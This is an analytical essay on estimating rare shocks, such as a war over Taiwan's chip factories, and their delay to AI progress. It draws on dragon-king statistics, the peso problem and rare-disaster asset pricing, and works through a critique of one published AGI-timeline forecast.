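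Sornette's financial example is a market that falls by 10% on three successive days. If a fall that large has a one in 1,000 chance on any given day and the days are independent, three in a row should happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades. Sornette explains them by bursts of dependence, in which one loss leads to the next.

Whether an event counts as a dragon king depends heavily on the model for the other events. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, examined 1,543 peak-to-trough falls in the NASDAQ share index. Nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers when they fitted a stretched exponential distribution to all the falls, but none were when they fitted it only to the tail. Similarly, among insured catastrophe losses in the United States, Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks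 of 11 September 2001 were all consistent with a power law fitted to the tail, although two of them looked like outliers when the fit covered every loss.

Sornette and Ouillon reply that needing a separate curve for the largest falls is evidence of another mechanism. But many ordinary distributions have a body and a tail of different shapes, which is why extreme value methods use a threshold. The wrong model can also easily create false dragon kings. In simulations in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), tests that should have raised a false alarm 10% of the time did so in 30–50% of samples of 30 observations when the true tail was moderately heavier than the assumed one.

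Very heavy tails make dragon kings especially hard to identify. Under a power law with exponent a, the chance that the largest loss is at least r times the second largest is r^(−a). For r = 10, this is 0.1% if a = 3 but 28% if a = 0.55. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates an exponent of 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents since 1980. The Fukushima disaster caused nearly 60% of the total damage from the 174 accidents in the paper's database. By the paper's rule of thumb, the largest event should account for roughly 45% at that exponent, so Fukushima's share is less anomalous than it sounds. The paper reports stronger evidence of a separate regime for the largest releases of radiation, but has measurements for only 33 events.

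The evidence that the largest earthquakes depart from the ordinary power law is mixed. Li and Sornette (2025), in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, compared two destructive Chinese earthquakes with smaller ones nearby. Using the earthquakes that preceded each one, they found p-values of 0.003–0.01 for Haicheng and 0.02–0.05 for Tangshan. They warn that the earlier earthquakes were few, and that small p-values are less surprising when researchers choose famous disasters to test. Other studies have repeatedly failed to reject the power law, although Li and Sornette think those tests may have been too weak.

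The case for dragon kings is therefore strongest where researchers understand the mechanism, as in laboratory fractures. In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, Sornette (2026) extends the idea to sudden cascades of violence, where the mechanism is much harder to establish. If an analyst has a specific reason to expect a dragon king, such as a war that would close most advanced chip factories at once, it is safer to model that event as a separate scenario with its own probability.

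### Limits for lost chips and for rebuilding

Modeling the ratio of normal to actual output, as Barro and Jin do, would keep the share of chip output lost below 100%, but it would give a total loss a probability of zero. Total loss is a real possibility for a product that comes from a few factories, since any war that destroys them all removes exactly 100% of output, however violent it is. The third option above, counting all such cases as losses at the limit, is therefore more realistic than a taper.

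The time needed to restore production has no comparable limit. The estimates of 20 months and 15 years for a conflict over Taiwan show how far apart reasonable limits could be, although they were not meant as upper limits. The table uses both as limits, along with an arbitrary limit of a century, for interruptions that last at least a month and follow a power law with a hard cut-off. The exponents are illustrative.

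| Longest possible interruption | Median, a = 0.5 | Mean, a = 0.5 | Chance of more than a year, a = 0.5 | Mean, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 2.7 months | 4.5 months | 8% | 2.4 months |
| 15 years | 3.5 months | 13.4 months | 23% | 2.8 months |
| 100 years | 3.8 months | 34.6 months | 27% | 2.9 months |

If a is 0.5, raising the limit from 15 years to a century multiplies the mean by 2.6 but hardly changes the chance of losing more than a year. An analyst who reports a mean should therefore show it under several limits and explain each one. One defensible limit is the forecast's horizon. In a forecast that runs to 2050, an interruption that lasts beyond 2050 counts only up to that date.

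A taper suits rebuilding times better than a hard cut-off, because there is no month by which recovery becomes certain. Under a pure power law, the chance that an interruption of x months ends in the next month is about a/x, which shrinks towards zero as the interruption lengthens. A taper adds a constant 1/c, where c is the corner value. With a = 0.5 and c = 180 months, the monthly chance of recovery after five years is about 1.4% instead of 0.8%, and it never falls below about 0.6%. Choosing c means judging how likely recovery would be in any given month after many years of failure, which engineers and economists may find easier than judging the longest possible interruption. That likelihood depends on whether the equipment makers, the skilled workers and the demand for chips would still be there.

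## The peso problem: calibrating from a record without a disaster

Fitting a tail model requires data on past losses, but the supply of advanced AI chips has never had a cut-off, meaning the loss of most new chips for months. Economists face the same difficulty with financial data and call it the peso problem. It arises when people rightly allow for a rare event that does not happen during the period studied. Their behaviour then looks mistaken in hindsight, and estimates based on that period are biased.

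### Mexico before 1976

Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than 20 years. Yet peso bank deposits paid much more interest than dollar deposits, and the peso traded at a discount in the forward market, where traders agree on an exchange rate for a future date. Anyone who moved dollars into pesos seemed to earn the extra interest without taking any risk. The usual explanation, generally credited to Milton Friedman, is that depositors feared a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

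If traders care only about average returns, the extra interest on peso deposits should roughly equal the yearly chance of a devaluation times its size. A 5% chance of a 46% fall would justify about 2.3 percentage points. With that yearly risk, a fixed exchange rate has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. A researcher with data only from 20 years without a devaluation would conclude that peso deposits paid 2.3 points a year too much.

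Krasker (1980) used the name in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. Some later papers mistakenly trace it to the crisis of December 1994, when Mexico devalued again. That devaluation is also a poor example, because the peso problem requires that people saw the event as possible and acted accordingly. The 1994 devaluation surprised financial markets, according to Truman, an official at the Federal Reserve.

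Krasker showed that the standard tests of whether a forward market is efficient can fail when there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate. His example was the market between the German mark and the pound during Germany's hyperinflation. Earlier researchers had judged that market inefficient, but an alternative test reversed their conclusion. The idea is older than the name "peso problem", and Lothian, Pownall and Koedijk (2013), in *I discovered the peso problem*, credit Irving Fisher with the first explanation of this type.

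### Rietz's crash and the equity premium

The longest debate about the peso problem concerns the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets. Mehra and Prescott reported in 1985 that US shares returned 6.98% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while short-term government debt returned 0.80%. Their standard model could explain only about 0.4 percentage points of the 6.18-point gap.

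In such models, γ measures investors' risk aversion. If their consumption falls by a proportion b, an extra dollar becomes (1 − b)^(−γ) times as valuable to them. With γ = 5, halving consumption makes a dollar 32 times as valuable, so investors will pay much less for an asset that loses value then. Mehra and Prescott treated values of γ up to 10 as reasonable.

*The Equity Risk Premium* (Rietz, 1988) added a rare crash to Mehra and Prescott's model. The table shows the risk aversion needed to produce a premium of 5–7% while keeping the safe return under 3%.

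| Fall in output in the crash year | Yearly chance of a crash | Risk aversion needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.1% | 6.4–6.9 |
| One half | 0.4% | 4.7–5.2 |
| One quarter | 0.8% | 9.8–10 |
| One quarter | 1.4% | 8.2–9.1 |

In Rietz's account, the high return on shares is no puzzle. Shareholders had been "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur".

Mehra and Prescott objected in the same issue of the journal that the crashes were far larger than any one-year fall in the US record. By Rietz's own figures, consumption per person fell by 22% in the Great Depression, but over four years. They also suggested testing the theory against past real interest rates, which should fall when a crash seems more likely because investors will pay more for safe assets.

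### Barro's foreign disasters

The theory attracted little interest until Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, looked in other countries' records for the crashes missing from the domestic one. He listed every fall of at least 15% in GDP per person in 35 countries over the century, leaving out five that followed the end of a war. The remaining 60 falls averaged 29%, and their frequency implied that a country had about a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster each year. Barro and Jin's later estimate of 3.8% also counts smaller falls.

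The United States contributed only one of the 60, the Great Depression. The intervals in the table assume that the events in each row are independent.

| Record | Events | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 in 100 years | 1% | 0.03–5.6% |
| All 35 countries | 60 in 3,500 country-years | 1.7% | 1.3–2.2% |
| Global shocks | 3 in 100 years | 3% | 0.6–8.8% |

Foreign data add less precision than they seem to, because 47 of the 60 falls belong to the two world wars and the Depression, so the falls are no more independent than those in Barro and Jin's list. Barro therefore suggested counting each of those three events as one global shock, which gives the last row. That rate is for the world, and in any one shock about half the countries avoided a 15% fall.

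Barro's calibrated model came close to the observed premium. Barro also had an answer to the test Mehra and Prescott had proposed, since expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars, when a disaster would have seemed more likely. The theory later became a leading explanation of share returns, according to Tsai and Wachter's survey *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* (2015).

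### Are the missing disasters plausible?

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) asked *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* and answered "Probably not". They first let the probability of each observed year differ from its frequency in the record, so that a single bad year in a century of data could have a probability above one in a hundred. The standard model still failed to explain the premium in the United States and in eight other rich countries.

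The United States may have been lucky, so they also looked at disasters worldwide. Those disasters were too small to explain the equity premium unless one struck every 6–10 years, whereas Barro's rate of 1.7% a year implies one about every 59 years.

Much of the gap comes from timing. Earlier studies had treated a fall that took several years as if it happened in one. If shares fall in proportion to consumption, a disaster of size b with yearly probability p adds about

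p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

to the premium. With p = 1.7% and γ = 4, a single fall of 40% adds 4.6 percentage points. Five successive annual falls of 9.7% reach the same low point, but if each comes as a separate surprise, together they add only 0.4 points. Investors fear one very bad year much more than several moderately bad ones, because the value of an extra dollar rises so steeply with the size of the fall.

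Ghosh and Julliard then built the distribution of disasters that would explain the premium with low risk aversion while staying as close as possible to the data. They simulated many histories from it, each as long as the real one. An equity premium puzzle rarely appeared in these histories, because most contained the disasters that investors feared. If disasters come every ten years on average, for example, the chance of 50 years without one is 0.7%, compared with 43% if they come every 59 years. Anyone who explains the premium by unseen disasters must therefore believe that the historical record is very unusual.

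Sönksen and Grammig (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Multi-Period Disaster Risk*, reached a more favourable result. Let m be today's value of a dollar received next year and R the return on an asset, including the original stake. Standard theory requires the average of m × R over all years to equal 1. In years without a disaster, the average should instead be

(1 − pD) / (1 − p),

where D is the average of m × R in disaster years. With p = 1.7%, γ = 4 and a fall of 29% in both consumption and shares, D is about 2.8 and the result is 0.97. A researcher who sets it to 1 in a quiet period has made an error of 3% before estimating anything.

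To avoid this error, Sönksen and Grammig estimated the disaster process from many countries' consumption data, simulated the disaster term, and used actual US data for the quiet years. They obtained a risk aversion of about 1.5, well within the plausible range, even though their disasters could last for several periods. But they had to drop the usual assumption about preferences and assume that investors also care about how soon uncertainty ends. They believe this assumption largely explains why their result differs from Ghosh and Julliard's. The disagreement is therefore mostly about investors' preferences, and more data on disasters might not settle it.

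A missing disaster can also distort estimates of other quantities, such as risk aversion. Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf (2021), in *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM*, start from an earlier estimate on postwar US data that put risk aversion at 89.8 and implied that people value future consumption more than current consumption. Estimates from simulated economies with rare disasters were similarly implausible when no disaster fell within the sample, because the estimation method adjusted both parameters to compensate for the missing disaster.

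A model can produce a large equity premium without any unseen event. *The Dynamics of Crises and the Equity Premium* (Branger, Kraft and Meinerding, 2014) pools 4,933 annual observations of consumption from 42 countries. In its model, consumption drops by only 3–7% at a time, but a drop can start a long crisis with further drops. With drops of 5%, the premium in normal times is 6.94 percentage points.

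Naebi (2026) tested the theory with forecasters' stated beliefs. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists each quarter for the probability that US growth will fall in various ranges. Naebi used the probability of the worst outcomes in Barro's model and two others as if it were investors' probability of a disaster. The models produced an average premium of about 3.3%, roughly half the historical one, although they did better during crises. Naebi regards this as an upper limit on what the theory can explain, presumably because very weak growth is much more common than a true disaster.

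Unseen disasters probably explain part of the equity premium, but the evidence that they explain all of it is weak. The statistical bias exists either way, and it also affects records unrelated to share prices.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the record of AI chip supply begins in 2012, when researchers showed how well neural networks performed if trained on graphics chips. The record then covers about 14 years without a cut-off. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is p and years are independent, the probability of seeing none in 14 years is (1 − p)^14.

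| True yearly chance of a cut-off | Probability of 14 clean years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 19% | 5% |

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% probability:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19%.

The 95% upper bound on the annual risk is roughly three divided by the number of years without a cut-off, or 21% for fourteen years. Such a record therefore rules out a cut-off every few years but hardly distinguishes a 1% annual risk from a 5% one. Lowering the upper bound to 2% would take 148 years without a cut-off.

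The upper bound is not a best guess. The simplest estimate, zero events divided by 14 years, is zero, which nobody should believe. A Bayesian estimate is positive but depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior belief about the yearly chance | Estimate for next year | Chance of a cut-off within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally likely | 6.3% | 40% |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours values near 0 and 100% | 3.3% | 23% |
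| Equivalent to one event in 50 earlier years | 1.5% | 14% |

The first two priors are supposed to add little information, yet one gives almost twice the ten-year risk of the other. With the third prior, the disaster-free record lowers the ten-year risk only from 17% to 14%. Any estimate therefore depends mostly on the evidence behind the prior.

### Why a clean record cannot inform severity

If shocks arrive at a rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This probability doesn't depend on the tail exponent, shape parameter or upper limit used to describe severity, so a clean record isn't evidence for one assumption about severity over another. If a Bayesian analyst's prior treats frequency and severity as independent, 14 quiet years leave the analyst's belief about severity unchanged.

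Smaller shocks in the record give some evidence about how heavy the tail is. Suppose an analyst had recorded ten brief interruptions above some minimum size, none of them ten times as large as that minimum. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the chance of this is (1 − 10^(−a))^10, which is 2% for a = 0.5, 35% for a = 1 and 90% for a = 2. The absence of a large interruption is therefore evidence against a very heavy tail, but only if small and large interruptions come from the same distribution.

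### A compute trend is conditional on no cut-off

Many forecasts extend a trend in compute from recent years. None of those years contained a cut-off, so the fitted growth rate estimates growth if no cut-off happens, rather than average growth across all possible futures.

The bias in the average may be small. If the stock of compute normally triples each year and a cut-off removes 90% of one year's additions, the delay is ten months. If a cut-off has a 2% chance of happening each year, the trend omits an average of 0.2 months of delay per year, which is less than the usual error in fitting such a trend.

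The forecast's range is affected much more. If growth in the clean years varied only between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold, a statistical program would produce a narrow interval for the next decade. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that compute will fall below its lower end. But the chance of at least one cut-off in ten years is 18%, and each would reduce that year's growth to 1.2-fold. The program can't account for this because its data contain nothing similar.

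Precautions can also look wasteful in a record without a disaster, as peso deposits looked too generous. A company that pays extra for a second chip supplier has higher costs than its rivals every year until the first supplier fails. An analyst who compared costs over the past 14 years would wrongly conclude that the company had gained nothing from the second supplier.

### Longer records and near misses

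Currency researchers have reduced the peso problem by using records that include the rare event. European governments changed their fixed exchange rates many times under the European Monetary System, and Flood and Rose (1994), in *Fixes*, used that record to measure the size of the problem. Corsetti and Marin studied a century of currency data, including the Great Depression and later crises, and found the data consistent with models in which the probability of a disaster changes over time.

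For chips, a longer record has to come from other goods. An analyst could study past interruptions to supplies of oil, rubber or metals that came mainly from a few places, but would have to decide how much that evidence should count. One approach is to give each year of borrowed data a weight below one. In Barro's data, the other 34 countries had 59 disasters in 3,400 years. If each of those years counts as a twentieth of an American year, they add about 3 disasters in 170 years to the one American disaster in 100 years, and the combined rate is 1.5%. Full weight gives a similar rate, 1.7%, but makes the estimate look much more precise. For chips, the weight could change the estimate as well, because no good in the older record closely resembles them.

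Near misses offer evidence from the industry itself. The rate of cut-offs equals the rate of threats (near misses and cut-offs together) multiplied by the share of threats that become cut-offs. If threats arise three times in 14 years and one in ten leads to a cut-off, the rate of cut-offs is 2.1% a year. The record supports the count of three much better than the one-in-ten share, because with three threats and no cut-off, the 95% upper bound on that share is 63%.

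A near miss can also be read in opposite ways. The helium shortage of 2026 could show that chipmakers can cope with losing an input, or that they were lucky the war stopped where it did. Evidence about what limited the damage can help decide between these readings. Outbidding other users of helium would probably protect chipmakers again, but they couldn't rely on a ceasefire coming just before stocks ran out.

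### Expert surveys and prediction markets on Taiwan

Experts can use information that event counts leave out, such as military preparations or the location of new factories. But they have lived through the same quiet years as everyone else, and their agreement may come more from shared reading than from separate evidence. A useful survey would ask separately for the chance of a blockade, the chance of an invasion, and the loss of chip output in each case. A single question about a "Taiwan crisis" would mix frequency with severity. Forecasters' records on common events are weak evidence of their skill with a 2% risk, because checking a 2% forecast takes decades.

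Prediction markets give a number that changes daily. In a typical contract, a "Yes" share pays $1 if China invades Taiwan by a stated date, and its price looks like a probability. Several adjustments come between that price and the chance of a cut-off. Take a one-year "Yes" share at 6 cents, a price chosen only for illustration:

- **Interest.** Someone who bets against an invasion pays 94 cents now to receive $1 in a year. If safe deposits pay 4% and the market pays no interest on stakes, this bet breaks even when the chance of an invasion is 2.2%. Even a trader certain of peace would pay no more than 96 cents, so "Yes" would still cost almost 4 cents.
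- **The value of money in a war.** Suppose traders' consumption fell by 9.6%, like world GDP in Bloomberg's war scenario. With γ = 4, a dollar would then be worth 1.5 times as much to them, and they would overpay for "Yes" as a form of insurance. Allowing for this lowers the estimate from 2.2% to 1.5%.
- **Failure to pay.** If traders fear that a war would close the market or delay payment, they will pay less for "Yes", and the price could understate the risk.
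- **Wording.** A blockade could cut off chips without meeting the contract's definition of an invasion, while the seizure of a small island could meet some definitions without affecting a factory.

These corrections matter most when an analyst extends a one-year price to a longer period. A constant risk of 6% a year gives a 46% chance of an invasion within ten years, while 2.2% gives 20% and 1.5% gives 14%. A multi-year contract removes the need to assume a constant risk, but it ties up traders' money for longer, which makes the interest correction larger. Quoted odds therefore need a date, the contract's exact terms and the corrections applied.

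### Why option and insurance prices overstate disasters

The market for share options is much larger. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays off in a crash. Analysts can use the prices of many options to calculate the risk-neutral probability of a crash, which is the probability that would explain those prices if investors did not mind risk.

Investors do mind risk, and they pay extra for money that arrives when they need it most. If a dollar is worth m times as much in a disaster as in normal times, a true probability p appears in prices as

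q = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With Barro's rate of 1.7%, a 29% fall in consumption and γ = 4, m is 3.9 and q is 6.4%. *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles* (Meyerheim, 2025) gives bad outcomes extra weight. A summary of that paper, *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8*, reports a risk-neutral probability of about 13% a year for the same true rate of 1.7%. The 13% comes from a model fitted to average returns, and nobody in the model believes it is the real chance of a disaster.

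An analyst can reverse the formula to recover the true probability:

p = q / [q + m(1 − q)].

A priced probability of 13% becomes 3.6% if m = 4 and 1.7% if m = 8.6. But m depends on how large the disaster would be and how much investors dislike risk, so the analyst needs to estimate the disaster's severity before converting the price into a frequency.

The correction is also largest for the outcomes that matter most here. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, de Vries (2021) compared the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the distribution implied by option prices, and found that the two differed mainly among the worst returns. On average, the worst 5% of returns accounted for 17% of the equity premium. Option prices don't clearly support the largest disasters either. Branger and colleagues cite an earlier study by Backus, Chernov and Martin, which found that option prices imply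 more frequent but less extreme falls than disaster models need.

Insurance prices further overstate the probability because premiums have to cover the insurer's expenses and the cost of holding enough capital to pay many claims at once. If cover for a total loss costs 4% of the insured value and half of that is for expected claims, the implied chance of a loss is 2%. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so their prices contain little information about an attack on chip factories. Specialist policies may cover war, but an insurer that doubts it could pay after a global war has less reason to charge for that case.

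Prices are still useful for tracking changes in perceived danger. If the price of protection doubles in a month while investors' attitude to risk seems steady, the perceived danger has probably risen. But fear tends to raise both the perceived probability of a disaster and the premium investors demand for bearing risk, and the two are hard to separate in a single price.

### Can an unseen disaster excuse any forecast?

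A forecaster whose prediction fails can always say the prediction allowed for a disaster that happened not to occur. Critics of disaster models object that this claim can rescue almost any theory. The objection is serious because a record without a disaster, however long, cannot rule out a sufficiently rare one.

Suppose a forecaster had predicted that compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, and it tripled every year for 14 years. The forecaster replies that 2.5-fold was the average with cut-offs included. If a cut-off removes 90% of one year's additions, the yearly chance needed to lower average growth (measured in logarithms) from 3-fold to 2.5-fold is

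p = ln(3/2.5) / ln(3/1.2) = 20%.

At that rate, the chance of 14 years without a disaster would be only about 4%, so the excuse fails. Ghosh and Julliard used the same kind of reasoning on share returns when they estimated how likely the observed record would be if the excuse were true.

But the forecaster can still defend the excuse by assuming a larger disaster. If one cut-off meant losing ten years of growth, the excuse would require a yearly chance of only 1.7%, and the probability of 14 years without a cut-off would be 79%. The record can't refute this version because it contains no information about severity. Evidence for a ten-year loss would have to come from other sources, such as engineers' estimates of how long it would take to rebuild the factories and train their staff.

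Forecasters can make the claim testable by publishing the rate and severity before the outcome is known, with separate evidence for each. They can also say what else should be true if they are right, as Mehra and Prescott did with interest rates. Someone who thinks the risk to Taiwan's factories has doubled might expect chip buyers to stockpile more chips and pay more for chips made elsewhere. If neither happens, the buyers may be complacent, but a forecaster who announced the test in advance would still have to count the result as evidence against the claim.

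The objection applies equally to forecasts that leave out disasters. A forecaster who predicts 3-fold growth and misses because of a war may call the war an unforeseeable outside event, but leaving it out of the forecast amounted to giving it a probability of zero.

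## Estimating the delay to AI progress from rare shocks

A complete estimate combines the yearly rate of shocks, the distribution of the delay each one causes, and the number of years the forecast covers. The inputs in the example below are all illustrative, and they are round numbers so that readers can easily replace them.

### The inputs

A shock here means a war, disaster, financial crash or other event from outside the AI industry that delays AI progress by at least two months. The delay is how much later the world reaches a given level of AI capability because of the shock. In this example, shocks occur independently at an average rate of 2% a year. The chip industry's 14 years without a cut-off are compatible with this rate and with much higher ones, so the example also includes rates from 1% to 8%.

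The delay X follows a power law with a hard cut-off, between L = 2 months and H = 60 months:

P(X > x) = (x^(−a) − H^(−a)) / (L^(−a) − H^(−a)).

With a = 1, for example, the chance that a shock delays AI progress by more than a year is (1/12 − 1/60)/(1/2 − 1/60), or about 14%.

| Delay from one shock | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 months | 48% | 31% | 11% |
| More than 12 months | 28% | 14% | 3% |
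| More than 24 months | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| More than 36 months | 6.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Median | 5.7 months | 3.9 months | 2.8 months |
| Mean | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The three exponents cover most of the range found for wars, disasters and operational losses, but none of those records measures delays to AI. The power law is also an assumption. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean as the middle column gives almost the same chance of losing more than a year (14%), but a chance about 20 times smaller of losing more than three years.

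### The chance of a long delay within ten years

With shocks at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one delay of more than x months in T years is, as before,

1 − exp[−λT × P(X > x)].

If shocks occur at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one shock of any size is about 4% in two years and 18% in ten. With a = 1, the chance of at least one shock that delays progress by more than a year is 1 − exp(−0.2 × 0.138), or 2.7%, in ten years.

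| At least one such delay in ten years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months or more | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| More than 6 months | 9.2% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| More than 12 months | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| More than 24 months | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| More than 36 months | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The average total delay per decade is 2.2, 1.4 or 0.8 months, depending on the exponent. These averages are a poor guide to what is likely to happen, because 82% of decades have no shock and the median delay is therefore zero. One decade in twenty has a delay of more than 13, 7 or 4 months, respectively.

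The formula considers each shock separately, but two delays of seven months would also add up to more than a year. A simulation can include such cases:

1. Draw the number of shocks in a decade from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 0.2.
2. For each shock, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and convert it to a delay with X = [L^(−a) − U(L^(−a) − H^(−a))]^(−1/a). If a = 1 and U = 0.9, the delay is 15.4 months.
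3. Add up the delays and repeat for many decades.

The total delay exceeds a year in about 5.6%, 3.0% and 0.6% of decades, only slightly more often than the delay from a single shock does. Simulation is more useful when the rate of shocks changes over time or one shock makes another more likely. It works poorly for the rarest outcomes because, if a = 2, only about four in 10,000 simulated decades would have a delay of more than three years.

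### Which input matters for which question

The next table shows how the ten-year chance of losing more than a year to a single shock changes with the yearly rate.

| Yearly rate | Any shock | Over a year, a = 0.5 | Over a year, a = 1 | Over a year, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 18% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 55% | 20% | 10% | 2.1% |

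The probability that any shock will occur depends only on the rate and the horizon. The average delay also depends most on these two, rising eightfold from the lowest rate to the highest but less than threefold from the lightest tail to the heaviest. The rate and the tail matter about equally for the probability of a delay of more than a year. A delay of more than three years is 33 times as likely at a = 0.5 as at a = 2, so its probability depends far more on the tail than on the rate.

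The upper limit matters most for the longest delays. A limit of five years rules out any longer delay. With a limit of 15 years, the chance over ten years of losing more than five years is 1.7% with a = 0.5, 0.4% with a = 1 and 0.02% with a = 2. Raising the limit from five to 15 years also raises the mean delay per shock from 11 to 19 months with a = 0.5 and from 7 to 9 months with a = 1, but hardly changes it with a = 2.

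The rate also has to match the threshold. With a = 1, an analyst who counted every delay of at least one month would have to raise the rate from 2% to about 4.1% to describe the same risk of long delays. Keeping the rate at 2% would halve the estimated chance of losing a year.

An analyst who can't choose between the exponents could average the results. With equal weights, the ten-year chance of losing more than three years is 0.6%, and 72% of that comes from the column for a = 0.5. The result therefore depends mainly on the weight given to the heaviest tail, which the average alone doesn't show.

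### A forecast that included war, pandemic and depression

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, is one of the few AI forecasts to put numbers on shocks. They use "transformative AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and got 0.4%. Five of the steps were technical or industrial, such as inventing the algorithms and building enough chips, and had a combined probability of about 1%. The other five steps required that progress not be derailed, two by deliberate slowdowns (through regulation or on the advice of AI itself) and three by shocks.

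| Cause of derailment | Reasoning for 2043 | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 5% for a natural one and 5% for an engineered one | 10% | 5% |
| Depression | 10% chance of a depression × 50% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 5% | 2% |
| At least one of the three | | 40% | 16% |

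The shocks are not the main reason for the low total. Removing all three would raise it only from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

The war estimate relied mostly on other people's forecasts. In July 2021 six superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. That is about 3% a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended to 36% over 15 years. They also used polls of international relations experts, in which an average of 8% predicted military conflict within the next year. Treating that share as a yearly probability gives 71% over 15 years, but the share of experts who expect a war is not the probability of one. The superforecasters' five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, which is weak evidence against their estimate because they had given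 that outcome an 86% chance.

The pandemic and depression estimates used a similar method with longer records. One study implied a risk of about 1% a year for a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza, or 18% by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reduced this to 5% for a natural pandemic that would delay AGI past 2043, partly because better technology should help contain it. For depressions, they counted one event that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, the Great Depression, when US patent applications fell by more than 40%. A single event is compatible with a wide range of rates, so their 5% estimate for depressions is only a rough guess.

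Spread evenly over 20 years, a 40% chance of derailment is a rate of about 2.6% a year. This rate and the 2% in the worked example measure different things. The 2% covers every shock that delays progress by at least two months, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only shocks that would push AGI past a fixed deadline.

A shock is more likely to make a milestone miss its deadline if the milestone was due shortly before it. Suppose the deadline is 16 years away, the rate of shocks is 2% a year and a = 1. A milestone otherwise due two months before the deadline has a 27% chance of missing it because of a shock. The chance falls to 4% for a milestone due a year before the deadline and 1.4% for one due two years before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI, if it came by 2043, would most probably come near the end of the period, which helps justify their high figures.

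Their 75% for war also depends on an unstated assumption about severity. In the worked example with a = 1, three quarters of shocks delay progress by more than 2.6 months, so a shock would have a 75% chance of causing a missed deadline only if AGI was due less than three months before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected an invasion of Taiwan to delay progress by many years, because the factories need constant supplies from abroad and moving production elsewhere is slow. That may be right for an invasion, but readers can't test the result with a shorter delay when they have only a single percentage.

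The column for 2100 shows the same effect. The world would be exposed to shocks for almost four times as long, yet the estimated chance of derailment falls from 40% to 16%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that progress could stop for decades and still recover before 2100.

### The commenters' objections

In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected to how it conditioned its probabilities. If the technical steps had only a 1% chance of being completed by 2043, then in the rare cases where they were, they would probably be completed only shortly before the deadline. That would leave little time for a later derailment, so the commenter thought the combined 62% chance of derailment, including deliberate slowdowns, was far too high.

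The forecasters replied that the derailments would come before transformative AGI. They restated the calculation as the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derails it, multiplied by the chance of avoiding derailment in a world otherwise on track. This answers the objection about timing. But the commenter had also pointed out that some of the estimates assume a less capable or more expensive AGI already exists, as when the essay argues that AGI would raise the risk of engineered pandemics. The forecasters agreed that they expected such an AGI well before transformative AGI. Shocks should then be less likely before this earlier AGI exists than after, and a single probability for the whole period leaves out this difference.

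The same commenter found a more serious inconsistency in the treatment of chips. A 30% chance of derailment by war seemed reasonable if production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but one of the technical steps assumed an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably spread factories more widely. The forecasters called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on the current distribution of factories.

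The commenter also argued that a forecast that includes derailments should include events that could put a late project back on schedule, such as an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AGI or an investment boom. Giving each event a 5% chance raised the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each would raise it to about 3%. The commenter admitted that getting a project back on schedule is harder than derailing one if most late projects are decades behind. The forecasters accepted that they had not explicitly allowed for these events and that doing so would give much higher numbers.

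This last objection also applies to the worked example, in which shocks can only cause delays. A war that cut off chips might also lead governments to spend much more on AI. A forecaster who uses the example in a complete forecast of AI dates should estimate the rate and size of such accelerations separately.

### Why past rates may not hold

The chip industry changes too quickly to safely assume a constant rate of shocks, because the next ten years may not resemble the period the data came from. For example, in 2026 Taiwan, South Korea and Japan replaced their main source of helium within a few months, so a record of earlier helium interruptions describes a different supply chain.

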